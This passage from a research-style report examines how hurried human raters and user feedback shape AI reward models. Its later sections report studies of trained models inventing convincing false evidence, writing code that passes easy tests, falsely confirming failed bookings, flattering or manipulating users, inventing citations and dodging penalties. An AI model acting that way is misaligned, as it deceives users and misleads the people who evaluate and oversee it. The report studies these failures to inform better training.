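| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

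The fullest design more than halved unsafe approvals, while approvals of safe requests fell by only six points, so participants were evidently telling the two apart better, not just refusing more. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step only reorganized that information, and the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

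Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe and judging them was their only job. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous request among many harmless ones while working on something else, which is closer to ordinary use. Busy users might not read a fuller prompt, particularly if it takes twice as long and appears dozens of times a day.

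Asking users for approval less often might therefore help as much as showing them more. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off area where actions can do little damage, cut permission prompts by 84%. Users would then have more time for each remaining request, though the result doesn't show that they use it.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Code review usually happens after the agent has finished. The reviewer sees the changed lines and decides whether to accept them. In interviews cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of fully reviewing agents' work.

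Reviewers can respond to AI-written code by doing more work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which an AI wrote fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Showing reviewers these fixes increased the time they spent looking at the code by 5.5%. Engineers said they felt they had to read and check an AI's fix before accepting the change. The increase disappeared when the researchers collapsed the fixes so that reviewers had to click to see them.

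The researchers treated the extra time as a drawback, which it was for a company that wanted faster reviews. But reviewers may have needed that time to check the fixes properly. We can't tell from a return to normal review times whether the reviewers still read the fixes or how many faults they missed.

Reviewers can also miss faults when they have more time. Contractors in the experiment by McAleese and colleagues missed many planted bugs in 50-minute reviews of a chatbot's code. An agent can change dozens of files at once, and neither experiment shows how the share of missed faults grows with the size of the change.

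Tidiness may be an especially poor guide to whether code is safe. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples written by people and by three language models. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security flaws. A reviewer who trusts simpler code could easily approve the riskier version. The researchers didn't test reviewers, and newer models may make different mistakes.

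### What carries over from short texts

Studies of agents directly support some findings from research on short texts. Annotators agree that something is wrong more often than they agree on where the error is, and planted errors reveal which raters approve work without checking it. Small studies also provide some evidence that people believe an agent's account of its work.

Other parallels with chatbot rating are extrapolation. Raters have rewarded confident wording and tidy lists in chatbot responses, so they may do the same with agents' summaries, but none of these studies varied a summary's style while keeping the work the same. They also didn't randomly assign reviewers different time limits to see what people miss when hurried.

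People pay most attention to the start of a chatbot's response, but this may not hold at all for an agent's long run. A user who comes back to a finished run often sees the end first, where the agent has put its summary.

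## How does a rater's shortcut become part of the reward?

Because a click doesn't record the rater's reason, a label based on a glance at a response's length counts as much in training as one based on careful checking.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

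chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. The chances depend only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Training works backward from raters' choices to find the reward gaps that best predict them. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 1. The formula has no term for why they preferred A, so the gap is the same whether the reason was accuracy, length or any other difference between the two responses.

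### A rater who sometimes checks

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a rater who judges a pair carefully with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a similar model in which each rater has a different probability of being careful. Coin flips pull every result towards 50–50, which shrinks the gaps between responses but doesn't favor any kind of response.

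A hurried rater has better options than a coin. Suppose that the rater checks the content with probability e, and otherwise picks the longer response. If a careful rater would prefer A with probability p, then

chance of choosing A, if A is longer = e × p + (1 − e)

chance of choosing A, if A is shorter = e × p

This leaves out ties, other cues and raters who read half of each response, but it is enough to show how a shortcut gets into the reward.

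Suppose the longer response is better in 60 of 100 pairs and worse in the other 40. Raters use the shortcut 30% of the time and check the rest of the time, so e is 0.7. When they check, they always choose correctly.

| | Pairs | Labels favoring the better response | Labels favoring the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Longer response is worse | 40 | 28 | 12 |
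| Total | 100 | 88 | 72 |

The labels are 88% right, and all 12 errors favor the longer response. If the raters had flipped coins instead of going by length, they would have made more errors, 15 on average, but the errors would have been split, with 6 favoring the longer response and 9 favoring the shorter one.

### Why length earns points

A reward model that scored only quality would predict the same chance of winning for the better response whether that response was longer or shorter than the other. In the table, the better response wins every time when it is longer but only 70% of the time when it is shorter. The model can fit both results more closely by adding points for length.

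To calculate how many, suppose that raters who check are right 90% of the time, since no finite gap predicts a win every time.

| | Better response wins | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|
| All raters check | 90% | 2.20 |
| 30% shortcuts, better response is longer | 93% | 2.59 |
| 30% shortcuts, better response is shorter | 63% | 0.53 |

Let Q be the points a response gets for being better and L the points it gets for being longer. Then Q + L = 2.59 and Q − L = 0.53, so Q is 1.56 and L is 1.03. If every rater had checked, Q would be 2.20 and L would be 0, so the shortcut has reduced the reward for quality and created a reward for length about two-thirds as large as the reduced one. This would happen even if longer responses were better exactly half the time.

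Real reward models can't measure quality directly, so they also use length as a clue to it. The longer response is better in 60 of the 100 pairs, so a model that could detect only length would learn from perfectly careful labels to score longer responses 0.41 higher. With 72 labels favoring the longer response, the gap would be 0.94. Some of a reward model's preference for length can therefore come from careful ratings.

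*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a more general version of this calculation. The paper is about distress among raters, but the algebra applies to any shared bias. If a share f of judgments comes from raters whose chance of choosing A has shifted by δ, the overall chance shifts by f × δ. In the paper's example, a shift from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the gap. In the length example, two equally good responses would go from 50–50 to 65–35, which adds 0.62.

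Shortcuts are especially likely to reverse the ranking of close pairs. If raters take the shortcut of picking the longer response 30% of the time, the shorter one gets most of the labels only if careful raters would choose it more than 71% of the time. If they would choose it 65% of the time, the longer response gets 54.5% of the labels, and a reward model that fits those labels will wrongly rank it higher.

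Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias like this makes the reward favor the trait raters prefer. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but the same reasoning applies to length. They prove that only comparisons between a response with the trait and one without it can create a reward for the trait. Whether they do depends on the average of the log-odds (the reward gaps that would explain the raters' choices), so a trait that wins most comparisons narrowly can still go unrewarded if it loses a few decisively. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it.

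Suppose the longer response gets 55% of careful votes in nine pairs and 5% in a tenth, where it contains a dangerous mistake. The tenth pair outweighs the other nine, so the average reward gap favors the shorter responses. If 30% of votes instead go to the longer response just because it is longer, the dangerous response gets 33.5% of the votes instead of 5%. Its loss then looks almost like a difference of opinion, and the average favors length. The shortcut weakens the evidence most in the cases where careful raters would have been most certain that the longer response was worse.

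### When more raters make it worse

A majority vote corrects occasional mistakes but fails when most raters make the same mistake, as in the 40 pairs where the longer response was worse.

If 60% of raters take the shortcut and three raters judge independently, the chance that all three take it is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore wrong 64.8% of the time.

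| Raters per pair | Majority wrong with 30% shortcuts | Majority wrong with 60% shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 68.3% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 75.3% |

Training on every individual vote would be somewhat better than training on the majority vote, because the training data would keep the 60–40 split. The reward model would still learn the wrong preference, but with a reward gap of 0.41 instead of 0.61.

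The 30% column is probably too optimistic, because its figures hold only if raters take shortcuts independently. Some pairs are long and technical enough to tempt almost everyone. If every rater takes the shortcut on 12 of the 40 pairs and nobody does on the other 28, the average rate is still 30%, but the majority gets those 12 wrong however many raters vote.

Shared working conditions also reduce the information a large workforce provides. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate chatbots.

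### Swapping labels on purpose

In the choice-blindness study, where raters failed to notice swapped responses, Wu also trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 161,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Before training, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs, but left the test pairs with their original labels.

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Correlation between reward and length |
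|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

Wu describes the correlation as rising from 0.16 to 0.39, but 0.39 is a different statistic that compares rankings instead of scores. On the original measure, the correlation rose to 0.29 at 30% and fell back at 50%, where the scores bunched near zero. The rise up to 30% suggests that random errors hide subtle signs of quality more than they hide length, which is easy to detect.

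When half the labels were swapped at random, the choices no longer contained any preference, yet the reward model still ranked responses partly by length. That tendency must come from the model or the training process, so a reward model can favor long responses even if its raters didn't.

Accuracy barely reflected the damage. With 10% of labels swapped, it fell by less than a point, but the reward model reversed 11% of the judgments it had made with clean labels. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when Wu swapped about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Models used in practice are usually even larger and may tolerate more errors.

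Test accuracy is even less useful when raters share a shortcut, because the test labels usually come from the same raters. In the 100-pair example with 60% shortcuts, raters choose the longer response in all 60 pairs where it is better and in 24 of the other 40. A reward model that scored responses only by length would therefore match 84% of the labels, while one that scored quality perfectly would match 76%. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the length-based model.

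Wu also swapped labels selectively. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model reversed 40% of its verdicts. Swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact, and the model reversed 23%. Raters are most likely to be unsure about close pairs and may judge those by length. But Wu swapped the label on every one of the close pairs, whereas real raters would label many of them correctly.

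### How few labels it takes

A small number of biased labels can be enough to make a shortcut part of the reward if the responses differ in nothing else. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, started with about 71,600 comparisons and added pairs of responses that differed only in formatting. Pairs labeled in favor of the version in bold made up 0.7% of the training data, and pairs labeled in favor of the version formatted as a list made up another 1.4%.

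A standard reward model trained on this mixture scored bold text higher 89.0% of the time and lists higher 92.5% of the time. Without the added pairs, it scored bold text higher 49.0% of the time. The added labels had such a large effect because only formatting could explain them. In an ordinary comparison, dozens of other differences could also explain the rater's choice. Shortcuts may therefore do the most harm when a rater chooses the tidier of two nearly identical responses.

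Li and colleagues also trained a reward model on a different dataset, in which the chosen responses were on average about 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones. On a separate test, the model's scores still correlated with length at 0.53. A few very long rejected responses could have produced the 84-token difference even if the longer response was chosen in most pairs, and longer answers in the test may have deserved higher scores. Even so, a developer can't rule out a length preference by checking average lengths in the training data.

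Reward models can also overvalue a cue that people barely respond to, or even dislike. Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten pairs to study five cues: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, the correlation between a cue and people's choices was −0.12, while for the reward models' choices it was +0.36. In ordinary training data these cues often appear alongside real strengths, and the reward models seem to have kept rewarding the cues when the strengths were gone.

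### What each format passes on

When a rater in the rice example simply chooses the long answer, B, training can raise the reward for everything that sets B apart, including its length, its headings, its extra reheating methods and the false claim about leaving rice out overnight. The reward model needs many other pairs to distinguish which of these mattered.

A slider or a pair of scores also records how strongly the rater prefers one response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on such graded labels and tests how they handle answers that are a step too high or too low, and answers that are completely random. Neither error resembles a length shortcut, which consistently favors longer responses. Grades are useful if raters save the ends of the scale for clear cases. But if a hurried rater marks a strong preference for a response whenever it is much longer, the reward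 model will learn a stronger preference for length than it would from a plain choice.

A mark on the sentence about overnight rice is much more specific, so the reward model can penalize that sentence without penalizing the headings or the good advice.

When raters mark passages, a rater who stops reading early leaves the rest unmarked. What the reward model learns depends on how the developer adds up the marks. Suppose each unmarked sentence earns a point and the rater stops after 10 of 30 sentences. The response gets 20 points for text the rater didn't read, so longer responses again score higher. If the developer only subtracts points for marked faults, the unread text adds no points, but its mistakes don't lower the score. If the developer averages over sentences, padding reduces the effect of the faults that the rater did mark.

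### Taking length back out

Developers may not need perfect raters if they can remove the preference for length afterwards. For rankings, they can use length-controlled scoring, much as LMSYS did for Chatbot Arena.

Reward models are harder to correct. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) balanced the training data so that longer responses won and lost equally often. On one dataset this removed the length preference, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On another, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

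A newer method edits the reward model itself. Before it gives a score, a reward model turns the response into a long list of numbers, which works like a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for the direction in that space that corresponds to wordiness:

1. They collect correct answers to grade-school math problems, and have a language model write a longer version of each that is still correct. The originals average 171 words and the longer versions 477.
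2. They run both sets through the reward model and average the positions for each set.
3. They subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, that runs from concise to wordy.
4. For any new response, they measure how far its position, h, extends along p, and remove that part before the reward model calculates the score.

In symbols, with p scaled to a length of 1:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

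The developer doesn't have to retrain the reward model or collect new ratings. Both versions of each answer are correct, so the direction should capture wordiness instead of quality, although a longer explanation may also be clearer.

Fein and colleagues tested this correction on five reward models, each scoring 64 responses to the same prompt. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In a separate test, an older model's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The correction lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

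The reward models also favored a confident tone. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with an admission of doubt. Using the same method to remove a direction for uncertainty made them less likely to score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one.

### What a correction can't know

Developers can remove only the cues that someone has thought of. Fein and colleagues needed examples of wordy and concise answers, and Li and colleagues also had to specify the cue before training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures a list of cues, including length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. A cue that isn't on the list stays in the reward. For example, Fein and colleagues found that reward models favor or penalize the writing styles of particular language models, a cue few developers would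 have thought to check.

Some cues are also hard to remove even when they are known. Fein and colleagues couldn't stop reward models from agreeing with users who were wrong without making them agree less with users who were right or causing other problems. Li and colleagues' method only lowered the correlation with length from 0.53 to 0.47. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points for agreement with a false belief, but this requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model could learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

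Corrections can also go too far. Fein and colleagues tested several newer reward models trained on data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length. These models penalized wordy answers so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. For one of them, removing the length direction slightly raised the correlation between reward and length.

The hardest problem is deciding how much of a length preference to keep. In the 100-pair example, the longer response wins 72 labels but should win only 60, and 12 of the labels are wrong. A correction that made it win exactly 50 would reverse at least 22 labels. At best, it would fix all 12 wrong labels and reverse 10 correct ones, raising the number of correct labels from 88 to 90. At worst, it would reverse 22 correct labels and leave 66 correct.

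*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trade-off of this kind. Its method fits a curve to the relationship between reward and length, then trains the reward model to stop following that curve. On HH-RLHF, one model's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter response, but fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

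Zhao and colleagues see the fall as a sign that the reward model no longer relies on a shortcut, and they may be right. When they used the corrected model to pick the best of eight responses, GPT-4 preferred its picks to a fixed set of responses 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the uncorrected model's picks. With length control, the improvement was larger, from 68.3% to 72.6%. But we can't tell from the human labels which of the lost matches were shortcuts and which were good judgments. The researchers acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons, and that the right correlation with length may not be zero.

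Bharadwaj and colleagues had a similar problem with formatting when they trained reward models on extra pairs in which the losing response had an exaggerated cue, such as jargon or needless lists. On average, the models' disagreement with people's choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already favored lists about as much as people did, and the extra pairs trained them to ignore structure that people wanted.

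Even a perfect correction can't recover a judgment the rater never made. If raters chose the long rice answer for its length, removing the points for length might leave the two answers tied, but the reward model would still have no label reflecting the danger of rice left out overnight. It could learn of that danger only from another comparison, in which someone had read the sentence and looked it up.

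## What does a model learn when it is trained on hurried judgments?

When a reward model gives points for length or a confident tone, training makes the policy's answers longer and more confident. A model that doesn't know how long cooked rice can safely stand on the counter can't easily earn points for accuracy, but it can add headings to any answer. If both earn points, the model will usually learn to add headings before it learns to be more accurate.

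*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links reward design to economists' principal–agent problem, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can only partly observe. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get higher scores and less of whatever the test leaves out.

### Qualities that earn no reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of this worry. In its model, a person cares about several qualities but rewards a machine for only some of them. The qualities compete for a limited resource, so past a certain point the machine can raise one only by lowering another. If the process settles, every unrewarded quality ends at its lowest possible level.

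Suppose an answer's value is its accuracy plus its polish, and limited effort means that accuracy² + polish² can't exceed 100. The developer rewards only polish.

| Stage of training | Accuracy | Polish | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Spare effort has gone into polish | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Some accuracy has gone to pay for polish | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Polish is as high as it can go | 0 | 10 | 10 |

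Training improves the answer at first because there is spare effort to use. Further training shifts effort from accuracy to polish, and the final answer is worse than the original. A developer who looked only at the first two rows would miss this decline.

The general result, that the person can end up worse off by any amount, depends on strong assumptions. The reward must completely ignore at least one quality, and training must maximize the reward. Each further trade of the ignored quality for rewarded ones must also be worse for the person than the last, and the ignored quality must be able to fall far enough that the loss outweighs the gains.

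Hurried raters don't fit all of these assumptions. If they sometimes check accuracy, the model is still rewarded for it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term misweighting for this kind of error, where the reward covers the right qualities but gets their relative importance wrong. In the example, a reward that counted polish twice as much as accuracy would lead to an accuracy of 4.5 and a polish of 8.9. Their total, 13.4, is close to the best possible, 14.1. The theorem applies more directly to mistakes that almost no rater catches, because avoiding them earns almost no reward.

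Developers also stop training well before the reward reaches its maximum, and they often penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point. Accuracy and polish don't always compete, since a model can put a correct answer under neat headings, but they do when the model lacks the answer, because a response that expresses doubt loses the points for confidence.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, the person can avoid the loss by regularly updating the reward to cover what matters most at the time. The machine must also change things slowly enough for the person to keep up.

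### When length was nearly enough

In 2023, a reward that ignored everything except length could do almost as well as one learned from preferences. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with ordinary reward models, then repeated the training with a formula in place of the reward model:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, regardless of its content. The researchers then compared each trained model's answers with those the model gave before this training.

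| Dataset | Where the preferences came from | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 58% | 59% |

The win rates come from language models imitating human annotators, and the researchers warn that these judges may be biased toward longer answers. But length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of only 48%. Answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and had a win rate of 56%, so they must have improved in some other way too.

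Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model prevented repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The result counts more against the learned rewards, which had added so little. On WebGPT, where raters had supplied the preferences, only 2% of the rise in reward came from better scores among answers of similar length, and the rest came from writing longer answers. Reward models have changed a lot since then, and some of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested penalize long answers too heavily.

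### Wrong answers that reviewers accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training of this kind also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model received a question about a passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read.

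In the other task, a model wrote short Python programs to solve assigned problems. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could write tests and run the code. Reviewers in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the models with three different rewards:

- For questions, a reward model that learned from people's judgments of similar arguments in an earlier study.
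- Also for questions, a reward model that learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- For programs, a rule that gave full reward for passing the two easiest of a problem's tests.

The rule for programs imitated the reviewers' habits. In a pilot, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with the reviewers' at 0.59, nearly as closely as the reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The reviewers' verdicts correlated less closely with whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

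| | Questions, earlier judgments | Questions, Arena votes | Programs, two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| False positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

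Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, reviewers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

The reviewers kept trying. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

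The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch for several reasons. When answering questions, the original model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for one answer. It also invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and picked out real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer.

The trained model's programs had fewer of the obvious errors that reviewers looked for first, but they were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions than the original model's. Reviewers who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test a reviewer tried.

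Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer or program was correct. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the misleading habits came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The experiment is weaker evidence about hurried raters than it first appears. According to the paper, the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, and raters were hurried only in the final test. The reward for programs came from a rule used in place of reviewers. No group had unlimited time to judge the results, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers an unhurried reviewer would have caught. Both models were also small (7 billion parameters) and older than today's.

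### Was the right answer ever within reach?

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the passages to about 480 tokens before giving them to the model, and didn't give the reward model any of the passage. GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the questions.

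A model in this position has little chance of learning to answer correctly. After training, it chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Training improved its arguments instead, because arguing better could still earn it a higher reward.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, but gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

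Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that developers with limited computing power commonly cut long inputs. The team hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The second point is fair. A reward model that can't see the passage is much like a rater who never opens it, so the experiment shows what can happen when nobody checks the source. But withholding the passage from the model being trained is harder to defend, because the model then can't base its answers on the text. A developer who wanted correct answers would at least let the model read it.

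The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the test with human reviewers, so we don't know whether their more accurate model's remaining mistakes were also more convincing. They retrained with only one of the three rewards. For the programming task, they found that the code had truncated about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

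The two sets of results fit the economic argument quite well. Training made the model more persuasive when it could not find the right answer, and more accurate when it could find the answer by reading, even with a reward model trained on quick public votes. The risk of teaching a model to persuade should therefore be greatest on questions that are too hard for the model and take the rater too long to check.

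### Training on thumbs-up

Ordinary users give feedback more casually than paid reviewers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

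In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the model learned to give it. When only 2% of the users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behave properly with the rest. It could identify the 2% because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward this behavior, so the experiment can't show how often real users would. They acknowledge that the feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. The booking case is the most realistic because hardly any user could see that the tool had failed, so someone might read every word of a false confirmation and still give it a thumbs-up.

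Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using an LLM judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a milder effect with real users. The researchers trained a chatbot partly on a reward model that predicted whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction, then randomly assigned users to different versions. The trained versions received more of these reactions and wrote in a more positive, bubbly tone. The version trained with the most weight on these reactions also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people like to leave a "Love" reaction on a friendly goodbye.

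### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. More tentatively, the company believes that several changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It also mentions the chatbot's memory of past conversations as a factor in some cases. An earlier company statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

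It is reasonable to infer that the thumbs-up data caused the problem, but OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the same update trained without that reward. We also can't tell whether users were taking shortcuts, since someone who wants support may read a flattering answer carefully and still like it.

OpenAI reports that before release, its automated evaluations generally looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' reactions. Users' approval was thus both part of the reward and part of the evidence that the training had worked. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

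Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both may be right, since users who complain have usually noticed a particular fault, but users may approve of a response without looking for faults.

### A model tuned for public votes

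In the same month, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, the public voting site. This wasn't the version that developers could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer.

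LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In them, the experimental version of Llama 4 wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It ranked second, or fifth with style control. The standard version later ranked 32nd.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told reporters that it was trying out different versions and had optimized this one for chat. It hasn't said what reward it used. The claim that Meta trained the model to write long, decorated answers because voters like them is inferred from the answers. A model trained on any reward that tracks votes could have picked up the same style without anyone asking for it.

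The rankings don't show how much the style helped, either. The experimental version dropped only three places under style control, while the standard version ranked 30 places lower. The two versions may have differed in much more than layout. Many models on the site also have nearly equal scores, so a small change in score can move a model several places.

### Citations that don't exist

Miroyan and colleagues found that voters rewarded citations even when they were irrelevant. More recently, in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 56.7% after the training that turns them into assistants.

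Asking for citations made the trained models invent far more of them and the original base models invent fewer, a difference of 47.8 points between the two effects. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect, so the models weren't inventing sources just to fill space.

Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that used the surface features of citations and didn't check whether the cited sources existed. It rated the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. A hurried rater who counted references would judge the answers in much the same way.

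That makes reward hacking, where a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track, a plausible explanation. But Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". The study predicted that inventions would rise most where the temptation was greatest, and they didn't. Trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may supply sources simply because someone asked for them. A researcher would have to change the reward during training to separate these explanations.

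Naboulsi also describes tests by Ren and colleagues (2026) on frontier models. The rate of invalid shortcuts, such as trying out answers until one fits, rose from 2.2% on easy science and math problems to 37.4% on the hardest. We would expect this if models turn to shortcuts when proper reasoning is difficult. But because the researchers tested finished models, the results don't show which kind of feedback taught them to take shortcuts.

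### Do different formats teach different habits?

A coding agent can be rewarded based on what users do with its work, without anyone writing a judgment. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes training the company's agent, Composer, this way. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits to the user's code. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) adds that Composer's rate of editing dropped sharply.

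Cursor had also thrown out examples in which Composer made a broken tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts never received a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A buyer who treats unmarked passages as neither good nor bad could create a similar loophole.

In these cases, the habit depended on what the feedback left out.

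| Feedback | What it left out | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Two simple tests of a program | Harder tests and readability | Code that passes easy tests but is harder to follow |
| Thumbs-up from a user who can't see the tool | Whether the booking went through | False confirmations |
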